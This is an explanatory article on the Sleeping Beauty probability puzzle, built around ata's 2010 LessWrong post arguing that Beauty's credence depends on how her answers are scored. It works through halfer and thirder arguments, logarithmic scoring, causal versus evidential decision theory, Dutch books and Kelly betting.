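# "If a tree falls on Sleeping Beauty...": answering the Sleeping Beauty problem by specifying the bet

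## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the 2010 debate behind the post

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in probability theory and the philosophy of belief. Beauty, the subject of an experiment, wakes without knowing what day it is and must say how likely it is that a coin landed heads. Some philosophers and mathematicians answer 1/2, others answer 1/3, and they have debated it in print since 2000. On 12 November 2010, a user called ata proposed a different solution in "If a tree falls on Sleeping Beauty...", a post on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning. In it, ata argued that Beauty's question has no correct answer until someone specifies how her reply will be scored, after which the answer can be calculated.

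In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday, interview her, and end the experiment. If it lands tails, they wake and interview her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget having woken, and then wake and interview her again on Tuesday. Nothing in the room indicates the day. She knows these rules before she goes to sleep. At each interview the researchers ask for her credence in heads, which is her degree of belief that the coin landed heads, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. People who think she should say 1/2 are called halfers, and those who think she should say 1/3 are called thirders.

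Credences are closely connected to bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a single toss of a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise. Its expected value, the sum of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is 1/2 × $1 + 1/2 × $0, or 50 cents. Someone with a credence of 1/2 in heads should be glad to buy the ticket at 40 cents and should refuse it at 60. Conversely, someone who will pay up to 33 cents and no more is treating heads as having a probability of about 1/3, or odds of 2 to 1 against.

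The reverse step assumes one toss, one ticket and one payment. If the researchers sell Beauty a ticket at every awakening, she buys one ticket when the coin lands heads and two when it lands tails. Halfers and thirders also disagree about whether the highest price she should pay then still measures how likely she thinks heads is.

### Where the problem came from

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff devised cases of this kind in unpublished work in the 1980s, and Robert Stalnaker, who learned of them from Zuboff, came up with the name. In 1997 the game theorists Piccione and Rubinstein included a version in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* and derived both answers. If Beauty's beliefs should match the long-run proportion of times she finds herself at each point in the experiment, each of the three possible awakenings gets a probability of 1/3. If she should instead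 divide the probability of each coin result among the awakenings that follow from it, the heads awakening gets 1/2 and the two tails awakenings get 1/4 each.

Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view about which rule was right, but they noticed a problem with the second. If Beauty is offered a deal at every awakening that pays her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs her $1 if it landed tails, a credence of 1/2 leads her to expect a gain of 5 cents, so she accepts. But after tails she accepts twice. Over the whole experiment, she has an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2, an average loss of 45 cents.

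Philosophers took up the puzzle after Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, argued for 1/3. In 2017 the mathematician Peter Winkler, in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, estimated the literature at about 100 articles. Winkler thought the thirders were ahead, and used "dualist" for people who think either answer could be correct depending on the interpretation or the phrasing.

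### The arguments for 1/2 and for 1/3

The main halfer argument is that Beauty learns nothing she did not expect when she wakes. On Sunday her credence in heads is 1/2, because the coin is fair, and she already knows that she will wake at least once however it lands. Waking therefore gives her no reason to change her credence. The probability of waking is 1 given heads and 1 given tails, so Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. David Lewis defended this answer in a 2001 reply to Elga.

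Thirders count awakenings. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, the coin should land heads about 500 times and tails about 500 times. The heads runs produce about 500 awakenings and the tails runs about 1,000, so only a third of all awakenings follow heads. Since Beauty can't tell which awakening she is in, thirders conclude that she should say 1/3. Halfers accept these numbers but think thirders are answering the wrong question. They argue that the coin lands heads in half of the tosses, and that interviewing Beauty twice after tails doesn't affect the coin.

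Elga also gave an argument that does not depend on counting repeated runs. When Beauty wakes, she could be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. Suppose she learns that the coin landed tails. Monday and Tuesday would feel exactly alike to her, so she should think them equally likely, and her credences in the two tails situations must have been equal before she learned this. Now suppose she learns instead that it is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until that night to toss it. Her credence in heads should then be 1/2, as it would be for any fair coin not yet tossed, so her credences in heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday must also have been equal beforehand. All three credences are therefore equal, and since they add up to 1, each must be 1/3.

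Lewis rejected the Monday step. On his view, Beauty initially assigns 1/2 to heads-and-Monday and 1/4 to tails-and-Monday, so on hearing that it is Monday she should raise her credence in heads to 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4), or 2/3. That is a strange credence for a fair coin that may not have been tossed yet, and Winkler calls the position hard to maintain. Double-halfers keep the credence in heads at 1/2 both before and after Beauty hears that it is Monday, so they have to find some fault with the usual way of updating on evidence.

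The thirder position also has an awkward consequence: Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 on Sunday, even though she can predict that it will be 1/3 on Monday. Elga conceded that she gets no new information about which possible world she lives in. But he argued that once she wakes, her own position in time is relevant to whether the coin landed heads, as it was not on Sunday, because if today is Tuesday the coin cannot have landed heads.

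### The LessWrong dispute of May 2010

In May 2010 a LessWrong user called neq1 posted an argument for 1/2, and the thread ran to more than 350 comments. neq1 told readers to trust the laws of probability over their intuitions, and argued that thirders were wrong to count the three possible interviews as equally likely. In one of neq1's examples, a coin has a 99% chance of heads, and Beauty wakes once after heads and 100 times after tails. In 1,000 runs there would be about 990 heads awakenings and 1,000 tails awakenings, so a thirder, on waking, would think heads and tails about equally likely. neq1 found this absurd, but a committed thirder can accept the result.

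Bets were part of the argument from the start. The statistician Radford Neal had supported 1/3 with a bet offered to Beauty at each awakening: she wins $2 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads. A thirder accepts, expecting 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about 33 cents. A halfer expects to lose 50 cents and refuses. The thirder does better, since tails brings in $4 over the two days and heads costs only $3. neq1 agreed that Beauty should take this bet but thought that her taking it was no evidence of what she believed. He responded with a bet in which she loses $1.50 on heads and wins $1 on tails, and only her last decision counts. A Beauty who uses 1/3 as her probability of heads will accept this bet and lose an average of 25 cents per run.

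The user Roko thought all this showed that people were arguing about the wrong thing. Crediting another user, Wei Dai, Roko wrote that it was futile to ask which probability was right before fixing the goals and the decision theory that would use it. If Beauty collects her winnings at each awakening and immediately spends them on a chocolate bar, she does best by treating tails as having probability 2/3. If the money instead goes into an account for use after the experiment, and she can collect only one win, she does better with 1/2. The user Jack, who leaned towards 1/2, argued similarly that a credence means a willingness to bet at certain odds, and that people disagreed because they had different bets in mind. Both wanted to see a payoff structure, which is the rule that determines which of Beauty's answers are scored, how often, and how the scores are combined.

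Others disagreed. PhilGoetz thought the problem was perfectly clear and the answer was 1/3, arguing that the story would not need the amnesia if the question were only about whether Beauty woke at least once. The economist Robin Hanson's objection seems more telling. He argued that a bet Beauty can win, collect and spend right away has a much more direct connection to her present state than one whose payment depends on what happens at some other awakening.

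On 11 May Morningstar (2010), a thirder, replied to neq1 at length in *Conditioning on Observers*, pointing out that when only the last decision counts, Beauty has to allow for the chance that her current decision will not count. After tails, half of her awakenings are not the last, so a thirder values neq1's bet at 2/3 × 1/2 × $1 − 1/3 × $1.50, an expected loss of about 17 cents, and correctly turns it down. The bet therefore does not refute 1/3. Morningstar's point also weakens Roko's pairing of payoffs with probabilities, because a thirder who calculates this way can get the once-only bet right without switching to 1/2.

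Morningstar also argued against the halfers with a variant. The experimenters pick a day number from 1 to 20, roll a 20-sided die and toss a coin. After tails they wake Beauty on the chosen day. After heads they wake her only if the die matches the chosen number. Both sides agreed that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/21, since a heads awakening is 20 times rarer. They disagreed about a version in which the experimenters choose *m* numbers, wake her once for each of them after tails, and wake her once after heads if the die matches any of them. neq1 compared the chances of waking at least once, which are *m*/20 for heads and 1 for tails, and got *m*/(20 + *m*). Morningstar compared the expected numbers of awakenings, *m*/20 and *m*, and got 1/21 for every *m*. When *m* is 20, this is Sleeping Beauty with 20 tails awakenings, and neq1's formula gives 1/2. Both did the arithmetic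 correctly but counted different things, and the wording of the puzzle didn't settle which to count.

In the comments, a user called cousin_it proposed a version without the amnesia. Someone tosses a hidden coin and asks a person to name a number, then writes the answer in a notebook once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails. According to cousin_it, the best number depends on exactly how the person cares about the notebook.

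Jack ran a poll in the same thread, in which readers voted on comments representing each answer. One-third scored 20 as the best answer and one-half scored 3. The result was much closer on whether the question was ambiguous, with 14 for "not ambiguous" and 11 for the view that it could reasonably be read as yielding either answer. These are only a rough guide, because they are net scores from a thread under a thirder's post. The user mattnewport complained of vote-rigging after an upvote for one-third left the score at zero. Jack had also seen the score rise and fall, and asked readers to credit that answer with one extra vote, though others suggested a withdrawn vote or a software fault. One vote would not have changed the result much. PhilGoetz was dissatisfied with the discussion, and complained in *Updating Part 1 The Binary Model* that years of debating probability problems had not made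 LessWrong markedly better at getting them right.

### The habits of thought that ata borrowed

Six months later, ata wrote in the post that so many reasonable-sounding arguments on both sides of a simple-sounding problem should have been a warning, but that most people, ata included, had ignored it and kept trying to answer the question. LessWrong's reference page on the problem, *Sleeping Beauty Paradox*, lists the post with 147 points and 28 comments.

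The diagnosis came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, whose essays most regular readers knew. One of his favourite examples is the question of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One person says yes, meaning that the air vibrates, and another says no, meaning that nobody hears anything. Yet they expect the same things to happen. Both think that a recorder left under the tree would pick up a crash and that no brain registered one. Yudkowsky's remedy is to "taboo" the disputed word, which means banning it and making each person say what they meant by it. Once "sound" is banned, these two have nothing left to argue about.

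Yudkowsky also held that beliefs should "pay rent" by telling us what experiences to expect. Somebody who believes that a kettle is hot, for example, expects to get burned on touching it. But once somebody has settled everything about the vibrations and the brains, insisting that there really was a sound doesn't lead them to expect anything more. ata thought that the dispute over Beauty's credence was similar. Halfers and thirders agree that half of the tosses land heads and that a third of the awakenings follow heads, so they seem to expect the same observations.

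ata explained that people can usually get by without asking what they mean by "probability" because its different uses nearly always agree, just as the two meanings of "sound" nearly always go together. Suppose one bag holds one white marble and two black ones, and another holds two white marbles and one black one. Someone draws a random marble from a randomly chosen bag, and it is white. The probability that it came from the second bag is 2/3, both as a long-run frequency and as a guide to any sensible bet. Amnesia and repeated questioning make these uses give different answers. When ata tried to say what "probability" meant without using the word, ata always ended up describing either the best bet to make or the average result of an experiment.

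The tree comparison is not a proof, though. Vibrations and hearing are plainly two things, whereas Elga took credence to be a single thing and noted that the argument for 1/3 did not depend on betting. ata replied that if a belief is about anything, its holder can describe a hypothetical experiment or bet, however ridiculous, that would test it. Anyone who can't, ata said, should ask again why they wanted the probability.

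## How the post turns one question into several bets

In *If a tree falls on Sleeping Beauty*, ata keeps the coin, the drug and the awakenings the same and rewrites only the interview. In each of the five rewrites, the researchers tell Beauty more about what they want from her answer. Two rewrites favour tails, and the other three treat heads and tails alike.

### Guessing for a dollar

In the simplest version, Beauty guesses heads or tails at each interview, gets a dollar for each correct guess, and keeps the total. If she always guesses heads, she wins $1 when the coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, for an average of 50 cents per experiment. If she always guesses tails, she wins nothing on heads but $2 on tails, because she is right on both days, for an average of $1. She should therefore always guess tails. Mixing her guesses doesn't help, because if she guesses heads with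 probability *q* at each interview, she expects 1 − *q*/2 dollars, which is highest when *q* is 0.

This bet alone doesn't give the figure 1/3. With equal prizes, Beauty will guess tails if she thinks it even slightly more likely than heads, so her choice fits a credence in heads of 49% as well as one of 33%. To get a number, the researchers have to vary the prizes. Suppose a correct guess of tails still pays $1 but a correct guess of heads pays $2. Always guessing heads now averages $1, the same as always guessing tails, so Beauty has no reason to prefer either. Anyone indifferent at those prizes is betting as though tails were twice as likely as heads.

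ata then changes which guess earns the money. Beauty guesses at every interview as before, but after the experiment the researchers pay her a dollar only if her Monday guess was right. Monday comes once however the coin lands, so each guess is worth 50 cents and she should be indifferent.

A thirder is also indifferent between the two guesses, so this indifference does not imply a credence of 1/2. She gives a third of her credence to each of the three possible awakenings, and only the two Monday ones can pay, so on waking she values either guess at 33 cents. Morningstar had made the same kind of correction in May to neq1's bet, in which only the last decision counted.

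### Surprise and long-run frequency

In the next version, which involves no money, the researchers tell Beauty how the coin landed and ask how surprised she is. ata thought that heads should surprise her no more than tails, and connected surprise with likelihood, which is the probability of an observation given a particular explanation. Beauty was certain to be interviewed however the coin landed.

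One reader disagreed, arguing that Beauty should be surprised to hear on Monday that the coin landed heads, and couldn't see what surprise had to do with likelihood. Suppose you wake to the smell of bacon and then learn that the boxer George Foreman is downstairs grilling bacon burgers. You would be astonished, even though Foreman's grilling makes the smell very likely. The example works because how surprising an explanation is also depends on how probable it seemed beforehand. ata could reply that heads and tails were equally probable on Sunday, but combining equal starting probabilities with equal likelihoods is the halfer argument from Bayes' rule.

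This is the weakest of the five versions. Information theorists measure the surprise of an event as minus the logarithm of its probability. On hearing "heads", a Beauty with a credence of 1/2 is surprised by 1 bit, and a Beauty with a credence of 1/3 by about 1.6 bits. Asking how surprised she is is therefore close to asking for her credence again. ata answered with a halfer's reasoning, and without a payoff we can't check whether that reasoning was right.

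In another version, the researchers ask what the frequency of heads approaches as they repeat the experiment forever. The undisputed answer is 1/2. Beauty could give the same answer on Sunday or Wednesday, and so could someone who had never taken the drug. One reader wondered whether the whole dispute was only about whether to count each awakening or each run of the procedure as one trial. ata settles this by wording the question in terms of runs.

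### A penalty for every answer

The last version returns to the original question about Beauty's credence in heads and adds a scoring rule. For each answer, the researchers charge her minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual result. In base 2, the penalty is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, 2 bits if it was 1/4, zero if it was 1, and infinite if it was 0. After the experiment, the researchers add up the penalties and Beauty pays the total in dollars.

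Forecasters like this rule because it rewards honesty. Suppose someone has a credence of *p* in an event and makes a single forecast, *x*. Her expected penalty is −*p* log *x* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *x*), which is lowest when *x* equals *p*. If the researchers interviewed Beauty once per toss, she would do best to say 1/2.

After tails, however, she answers twice and pays twice. If she says 1/2, she pays 1 bit on heads and 2 bits on tails, or 1.5 on average. If she says 1/3, heads costs her log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. On tails she has given the truth a probability of 2/3, which costs about 0.585 bits each time and 1.170 in total. Her average falls to about 1.377. She can also go too far towards tails:

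| Stated credence in heads | Penalty after heads (bits) | Total penalty after tails (bits) | Average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.500 |
| 1/3 | 1.585 | 1.170 | 1.377 |
| 1/4 | 2.000 | 0.830 | 1.415 |
| 1/10 | 3.322 | 0.304 | 1.813 |

A little calculus confirms that no other answer beats 1/3. Let *x* be the credence she states, and assume that she states the same one on both days. Her expected score, which is the average penalty with its sign reversed, is

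S(*x*) = [log *x* + 2 log(1 − *x*)] / 2.

The base of the logarithm only changes the units, so we can use natural logarithms. The slope of S is then [1/*x* − 2/(1 − *x*)] / 2, which is zero when 1 − *x* = 2*x*, so *x* = 1/3. The curve bends downwards everywhere between 0 and 1, so this is the maximum.

The 2 in the formula is the number of times Beauty answers after tails. If she wakes *k* times after tails and once after heads, she should maximise [log *x* + *k* log(1 − *x*)] / 2, and the best answer is 1/(1 + *k*). This is 1/2 for one tails awakening and 1/1,000,001 for a million. The same method works for a biased coin if each logarithm is weighted by the probability of that result times the number of answers it leads to. neq1's coin has a 99% chance of heads and leads to 100 awakenings after tails, so the weights are 0.99 for heads and 1 for tails. The best answer is therefore 0.99/1.99,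 or just under 1/2, which neq1 thought absurd as a credence.

A commenter who had written an undergraduate thesis on the problem also found the million-awakening figure absurd. The commenter compared it to saying that Mount Everest is only a metre high because one expects to hear the question 8,848 times. Someone replied that if each of the million awakenings came with a bet, betting on tails would clearly win. The reply is correct about the bet, but the commenter was objecting to a claim about belief, and had said that adding a wager would change the experiment.

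The thesis writer also proposed a variant in which Beauty wakes at 8:00 after heads, while after tails a second coin decides whether she wakes at 7:00 or 9:00. She could be in any of five situations, one with heads and four with tails, so a thirder who gives them equal probability would have to say 1/5. But Beauty still answers only twice after tails, so her best answer under the logarithmic penalty is still 1/3. Thirders can also keep 1/3 by using Elga's argument, which makes heads-and-Monday as likely as tails-and-Monday. The second coin only splits each tails day in two, so the four tails situations get 1/6 each and heads stays at 1/3.

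Another reader found a way to beat 1.377 bits. When Beauty wakes, she looks at her left shoe. If the lace is tied, she says 1/2 and unties it. If it is already untied, she concludes that it is Tuesday and the coin landed tails, so she says 0. She won't remember the plan on Tuesday, but she will think of it again and realise that she has already carried it out. She loses 1 bit after heads. After tails she loses 1 bit on Monday and nothing on Tuesday, so her average loss is 1 bit, provided that nobody reties the lace.

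The reader admitted that this was "kinda cheating", and it does break the rule that Beauty has no clue which day it is. But it shows why the amnesia matters, because being interviewed twice would not push her towards 1/3 if she could give a different answer the second time.

The result also depends on how the researchers combine the penalties. If they count only the penalty for Monday's answer, she should say 1/2. *samshap's shortform* later noted that 1/2 is also best if they add up only the penalties for predictions she remembers making.

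### Why the marbles need no payoff

ata did not think that every question about probability needs a bet attached. With the two bags of marbles, 2/3 is the only sane probability to use, however one turns the question into a bet. People can therefore work out the answer first and decide later what to do with it. In 6,000 draws they can expect 3,000 white marbles, of which 1,000 come from the bag with one white marble and 2,000 from the bag with two.

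A small change spoils this. Suppose that whenever the white marble comes from the bag with two, the experimenter asks the question twice, wipes the person's memory in between, and adds up the penalties. The 3,000 white marbles now lead to 4,000 interviews for the bag with two and 1,000 for the other. The best answer rises to 4/5, although the bags, the marbles and the method of drawing are unchanged. Anyone asking for "the probability" has to say whether they mean the share of white marbles or the share of interviews.

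ata expected the same trouble wherever several copies of a person might be answering at once, and used a comic example in which the film villain Dr Evil gets a phone call while preparing to fire a laser at Washington. In cases like these, a person may not know how many of the answers count or how someone will combine them.

### "Why do you want to know?"

ata did concede something to the halfers. The usual rules of probability theory, ata wrote, do seem to tell Beauty to assign 0.5 to heads, since she knew on Sunday that she would wake. Even so, ata thought that when the researchers ask for her credence, "Why do you want to know?" is a much better reply than "0.5". Once she knows how they will grade her, she can work out the most useful answer.

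ata thought that specifying the bet dissolves the question, just as specifying air vibrations or hearing dissolves the question about the tree, though it could look like a dodge. Given the full rules of the dollar-a-guess game, a halfer and a thirder can both work out that guessing tails earns more. Given the Monday-only rules, both can see that Beauty's guess doesn't matter. If they still argue about her true credence after agreeing on this, ata would ask what difference the answer could make.

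The concession fits poorly with this, because if the usual rules really give 1/2, the original question already has an answer, even if it isn't a useful one. One reader thought ata had conceded too much. The reader argued that without new information, the odds should stay the same only if no old information has been lost. On Sunday Beauty knows what day it is and that she has had no interviews, but when she wakes she knows neither. If she wakes on Wednesday and finds that there is no interview, she learns that the experiment is over, and her credence in heads returns from 1/3 to 1/2. Another commenter agreed. The argument explains how a credence could change without new evidence, but not why forgetting the day should change it to 1/3 in particular.

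Beauty might also ask why the researchers want to know and get no reply. In the May discussion, NancyLebovitz suggested, perhaps as a joke, that 5/12 might be a good answer if nobody could tell whether the question called for 1/2 or 1/3. Another user, thomblake, thought this midpoint should do best over many such cases. Under logarithmic penalties, the best answer is slightly lower. Suppose Beauty thinks the researchers are equally likely to penalize every answer or only Monday's. If the coin lands tails, the expected number of penalized answers is then 1.5, so her best answer is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 2/5. She doesn't need to know the payoff structure for certain, as long as she can assign probabilities to the possibilities.

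### What readers made of it

Jack called the post clean and well argued, but asked whether the earlier discussion had already made basically all of its points. That is a fair question about the central idea, which Roko and Jack had both raised in May. ata added the worked series of cases and the comparison with the falling tree.

Jack had also proposed a payoff scheme in May that produces 1/2, and thought it less awkward than some of ata's. Before the experiment, Beauty bets a prince $10 at even odds that the coin will land heads. Whenever she wakes, she may switch to tails, but she then loses $20 if she is wrong and still wins only $10 if she is right. If she applies a probability of 1/3 for heads directly to the choice, switching appears to break even and keeping the bet appears to lose $3.33. In fact, over many runs, keeping the bet breaks even and always switching loses an average of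 $5. The user timtyler had objected that this was a poor way to measure what Beauty believes at a particular moment. A bet meant to do that should pay out, since otherwise she may have no reason to bet as she really thinks.

Jack knew of no way to define the probability of a one-off event except through hypothetical bets. Another reader pointed out that the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whose probability textbook is popular on LessWrong, thought betting too vulgar a foundation for the theory. Jaynes complained that if probabilities depended on the form of the wager, a well-posed question could have more than one right answer. ata could accept that point and deny that Beauty's question is well posed. A third commenter saw no conflict, since the everyday word "probability" can be ambiguous even if Jaynes had a more precise concept in mind.

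Some readers accepted the post's account of the problem but thought its solution went too far. One suggested counting expected frequencies and leaving decision theory out. On average, a run of the experiment contains 1.5 awakenings, of which 0.5 follow heads. The 1.5 is an average count, not a probability, so it can exceed 1. Dividing 0.5 by 1.5 gives 1/3 without mentioning payoffs. This method is tidy, but it still requires deciding that awakenings are the right thing to count.

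Another commenter pointed out that bets can be described just as vaguely as probabilities. If the researchers say only that they will ask Beauty how the coin landed and give her $1 if she is correct, they haven't said whether she can win a second dollar on Tuesday, and her best guess depends on that. Probability statements can also be precise. The chance of heads given that Beauty is interviewed at least once during the week is 1/2. The commenter took the chance of tails given that she is being interviewed today, which could be Monday or Tuesday, to be 2/3. A halfer would dispute that second figure, so more careful wording doesn't settle the argument by itself.

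The harshest critic voted the post down and saw no good reason "to kick this dead horse again". The critic said ata had given no fair evidence that people are clearer about payoffs than about probabilities, and had then concluded that probability was meaningless and useless. ata was surprised by this reading and denied it, claiming only that some ambiguous questions about probability are disguised versions of less ambiguous questions about payoffs. ata accepted that people can be unclear about payoffs too, and that rephrasing a problem as a bet won't always help. The marble example supports ata's denial, since it treats 2/3 as a perfectly good probability.

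Another reader liked the approach but felt that it didn't do justice to the halfers. The reader argued that some halfers would accept different odds from thirders on the same bets, and that a clever bookmaker could take these halfers' money. If so, they disagree with thirders about more than the meaning of a word. Someone replied that nobody can say whether Beauty loses money until they have specified her rewards, which was the point of the post. But the objection still applies once the rewards are known, because people who disagree about how a belief should guide a choice can choose differently under the same payoff rules.

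## What the bets need from decision theory

Suppose Beauty wakes and has to guess how the coin landed, knowing exactly how the researchers will pay her. If it landed tails, she also guesses on another day, but she can't remember that guess or consult the self who makes it. To work out what today's guess is worth, she needs a rule for taking the other guess into account, and the payoff structure doesn't supply one.

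ata avoided this difficulty by asking what Beauty should intend. The $1 average for guessing tails is the value of a policy, a rule for acting that she chooses as if before the experiment and follows at every awakening. Before the experiment everyone gives heads a probability of 1/2, so halfers and thirders value each policy alike. But the researchers question Beauty after she wakes. By then halfers and thirders disagree about the coin, and decision theorists disagree about how she should act on her beliefs.

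### Two bets, recomputed on waking

According to causal decision theory (CDT), Beauty should judge an act only by what it causes. Today's guess can't change her guess on the other day, so she treats the other guess as fixed. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should judge an act by what she would expect if she learned that she had done it. She has the same beliefs and reasons at every awakening, so if she finds herself guessing tails today, she should expect to guess tails on the other day too.

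In the game that pays a dollar for each correct guess, a halfer who uses CDT values either guess at 1/2 × $1, or 50 cents. She leaves out any dollar from the other day because today's guess doesn't affect it. A halfer who uses EDT includes that dollar, so she values a guess of tails at 1/2 × $2, or $1. Thirders make the same calculations with a probability of 2/3 for tails.

When only Monday's guess can pay, the CDT halfer gives a credence of 1/2 to heads-and-Monday and 1/4 to tails-and-Monday, so heads looks twice as good to her. Someone using EDT doesn't mind which day it is, since she expects her guess today to match Monday's. In dollars, the values are:

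| Beauty's reasoning | Every guess pays: heads | Every guess pays: tails | Only Monday pays: heads | Only Monday pays: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| CDT thirder | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| EDT halfer | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| EDT thirder | 1/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Policy chosen on Sunday | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

ata thought that Beauty should guess tails in the first game and be indifferent in the second. Only the CDT thirder and the EDT halfer agree on both. In the first game a guess of tails can win twice, so Beauty has to double its weight once. The thirder does this in her credence and the EDT halfer in her payoffs. The CDT halfer never does it, and the EDT thirder does it twice.

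This is a problem for ata's claim that the answer is easy once Beauty knows how the researchers will grade her. A CDT halfer can know every rule of the dollar-a-guess game and see on Sunday that guessing tails earns more, but when she wakes, she finds no reason to prefer tails.

The logarithmic penalty gives the same pairings. The CDT thirder and the EDT halfer both minimise their expected penalty by stating 1/3. The CDT halfer states 1/2, while the EDT thirder gives tails four times the weight of heads and states 1/5. So a rule that normally rewards honesty leads an EDT halfer to state a number she doesn't believe, and a researcher who reads "1/3" on Beauty's answer sheet can't tell whether she is a thirder.

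ata may have seen some of this coming, since the post ended by promising a sequel about problems that stay confusing even when they specify a payoff structure.

### Bets that guarantee a loss

In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock turned the CDT halfer's trouble into a Dutch book, which is a set of bets, each acceptable to the bettor when offered, that together guarantee a loss. In 2010 another philosopher, Rachael Briggs, constructed one against the EDT thirder. In both, a bookmaker offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another at every awakening:

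| Dutch book | Sunday's bet | Bet at each awakening | Total after heads | Total after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock's, against the CDT halfer | −15 on heads, +15 on tails | +10 on heads, −10 on tails | −5 | 15 − 20 = −5 |
| Briggs's, against the EDT thirder | +15 on heads, −15 on tails | −20 on heads, +5 on tails | −5 | −15 + 10 = −5 |

The victim thinks each bet is exactly fair, so the bookmaker adds a few cents to make her want it. Frank Arntzenius had already noticed in 2002 that a halfer can avoid bets like Hitchcock's by using EDT. This halfer counts the loss after tails as 20, expects to lose 5 on average, and refuses. In Briggs's Dutch book, the EDT thirder values the waking bet at 1/3 × −20 + 2/3 × 10, which is zero before the extra cents. An EDT halfer or a CDT thirder would refuse the bet because they would expect to lose money.

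A fair test has to rule out a bookmaker who knows more than Beauty, since he could beat anyone. Suppose he sells her a ticket on Sunday for 15 that pays 30 on heads, and another on Monday for 20 that pays 30 on tails. A thirder seems willing to buy both, and loses 5 however the coin lands. But the scheme works only if he knows not to sell the second ticket again on Tuesday. If Beauty knows that he sells it only on Mondays, she can infer the day from his offer. Her credence in tails then drops to 1/2, and she refuses. Hitchcock's own book meets the requirement, since the bookmaker could take the same drug as Beauty and still offer the right bets.

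Briggs proved that CDT thirders and EDT halfers are both immune to Dutch books when every awakening gives Beauty the same information. Both accept a bet exactly when its payoffs for heads and tails, each multiplied by that result's probability on Sunday and by the number of awakenings it leads to, add up to more than zero. Halfers can therefore keep 1/2 if they accept EDT, and Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends 1/2 partly by arguing that Beauty should accept EDT.

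But EDT can lead halfers into a sure loss when the awakenings differ slightly. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, imagines that Beauty wakes on both days in a coloured room. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a ticket that pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket that pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite of Monday's colour. If she always buys, she gets 22 − 24 when Tuesday's room is grey and −20 + 9 + 9 when it isn't, so she loses 2 either way.

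If she wakes in a white room, it could be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Halfers and thirders should both assign each possibility a probability of 1/3, so the second ticket is worth 2/3 × 33 = 22. Someone using CDT won't pay 24 for it. Someone using EDT reasons that if she buys in a white room, she also buys in a black one. Her expected gain is then 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she buys.

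She goes wrong by counting the black-room purchases that win and missing the one that loses. Buying in a black room costs her 24 if Tuesday's room is grey, but when she is in a white room she has already ruled that case out. She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer answers that a brain scan might have shown her that room colour doesn't affect her decisions. He also gives a version without amnesia, in which two women who think alike bet from a shared account, though he is less sure that a joint loss would show that either is irrational. Since halfers and thirders agree about the credences here, the fault seems to lie with EDT rather than with the halfer's answer of 1/2.

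### Betting for growth

These Dutch books also assume that Beauty wants the most money on average. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) thinks this is a mistake when Beauty bets repeatedly from the same savings. Suppose that at each awakening she stakes a fraction *b* of her wealth on tails at even odds, and carries her wealth into the next run. To maximise her average wealth, she should stake everything every time, but the first heads would then leave her with nothing. The Kelly criterion, a rule for long-run growth, is to maximise the average logarithm of wealth instead.

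A heads run multiplies Beauty's wealth by 1 − *b*, and a tails run multiplies it by (1 + *b*)². Before the experiment, with a probability of 1/2 for each, she should maximise

1/2 log(1 − *b*) + 1/2 × 2 log(1 + *b*).

A thirder who considers a single bet on waking maximises

1/3 log(1 − *b*) + 2/3 log(1 + *b*).

The second expression is two thirds of the first, so both are highest at the same stake. The slope is zero when 2(1 − *b*) = 1 + *b*, so *b* = 1/3. At this stake, one heads run and one tails run together multiply her wealth by 2/3 × 4/3 × 4/3, a gain of about 19%.

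This is ata's logarithmic penalty in another form. If *x* is the credence in heads that Beauty states, replacing *b* with 1 − 2*x* turns one problem into the other, apart from a constant. The best *x* and the best *b* are both 1/3 only by coincidence. With three awakenings after tails, the best stated credence would be 1/4 and the best stake 1/2.

Abramowitz also argues that a Beauty who bets for growth can be exploited if she is a halfer but not if she is a thirder. The argument gives another way to exploit CDT halfers, who judge each waking bet on its own, but not halfers in general. A CDT halfer accepts a bet that multiplies her wealth by 3/2 on heads and by slightly more than 2/3 on tails, because a win and a loss together leave her slightly ahead. After tails she takes it twice and keeps only about 4/9 of her money. A halfer who allowed for both bets would multiply 3/2 by 4/9, get 2/3,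 and refuse. She would also stake 1/3 of her money on tails, as the thirder does.

### When one choice changes the value of another

So far the CDT thirder has made every bet correctly. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) proved that she always will in what he calls additive games, where her choice at one awakening doesn't affect what she earns at another, how often she wakes, or what she knows when she does. In these games, which include all of ata's bets, the CDT thirder gets the highest average total that any policy could give her. Conitzer shows that a CDT halfer sometimes doesn't.

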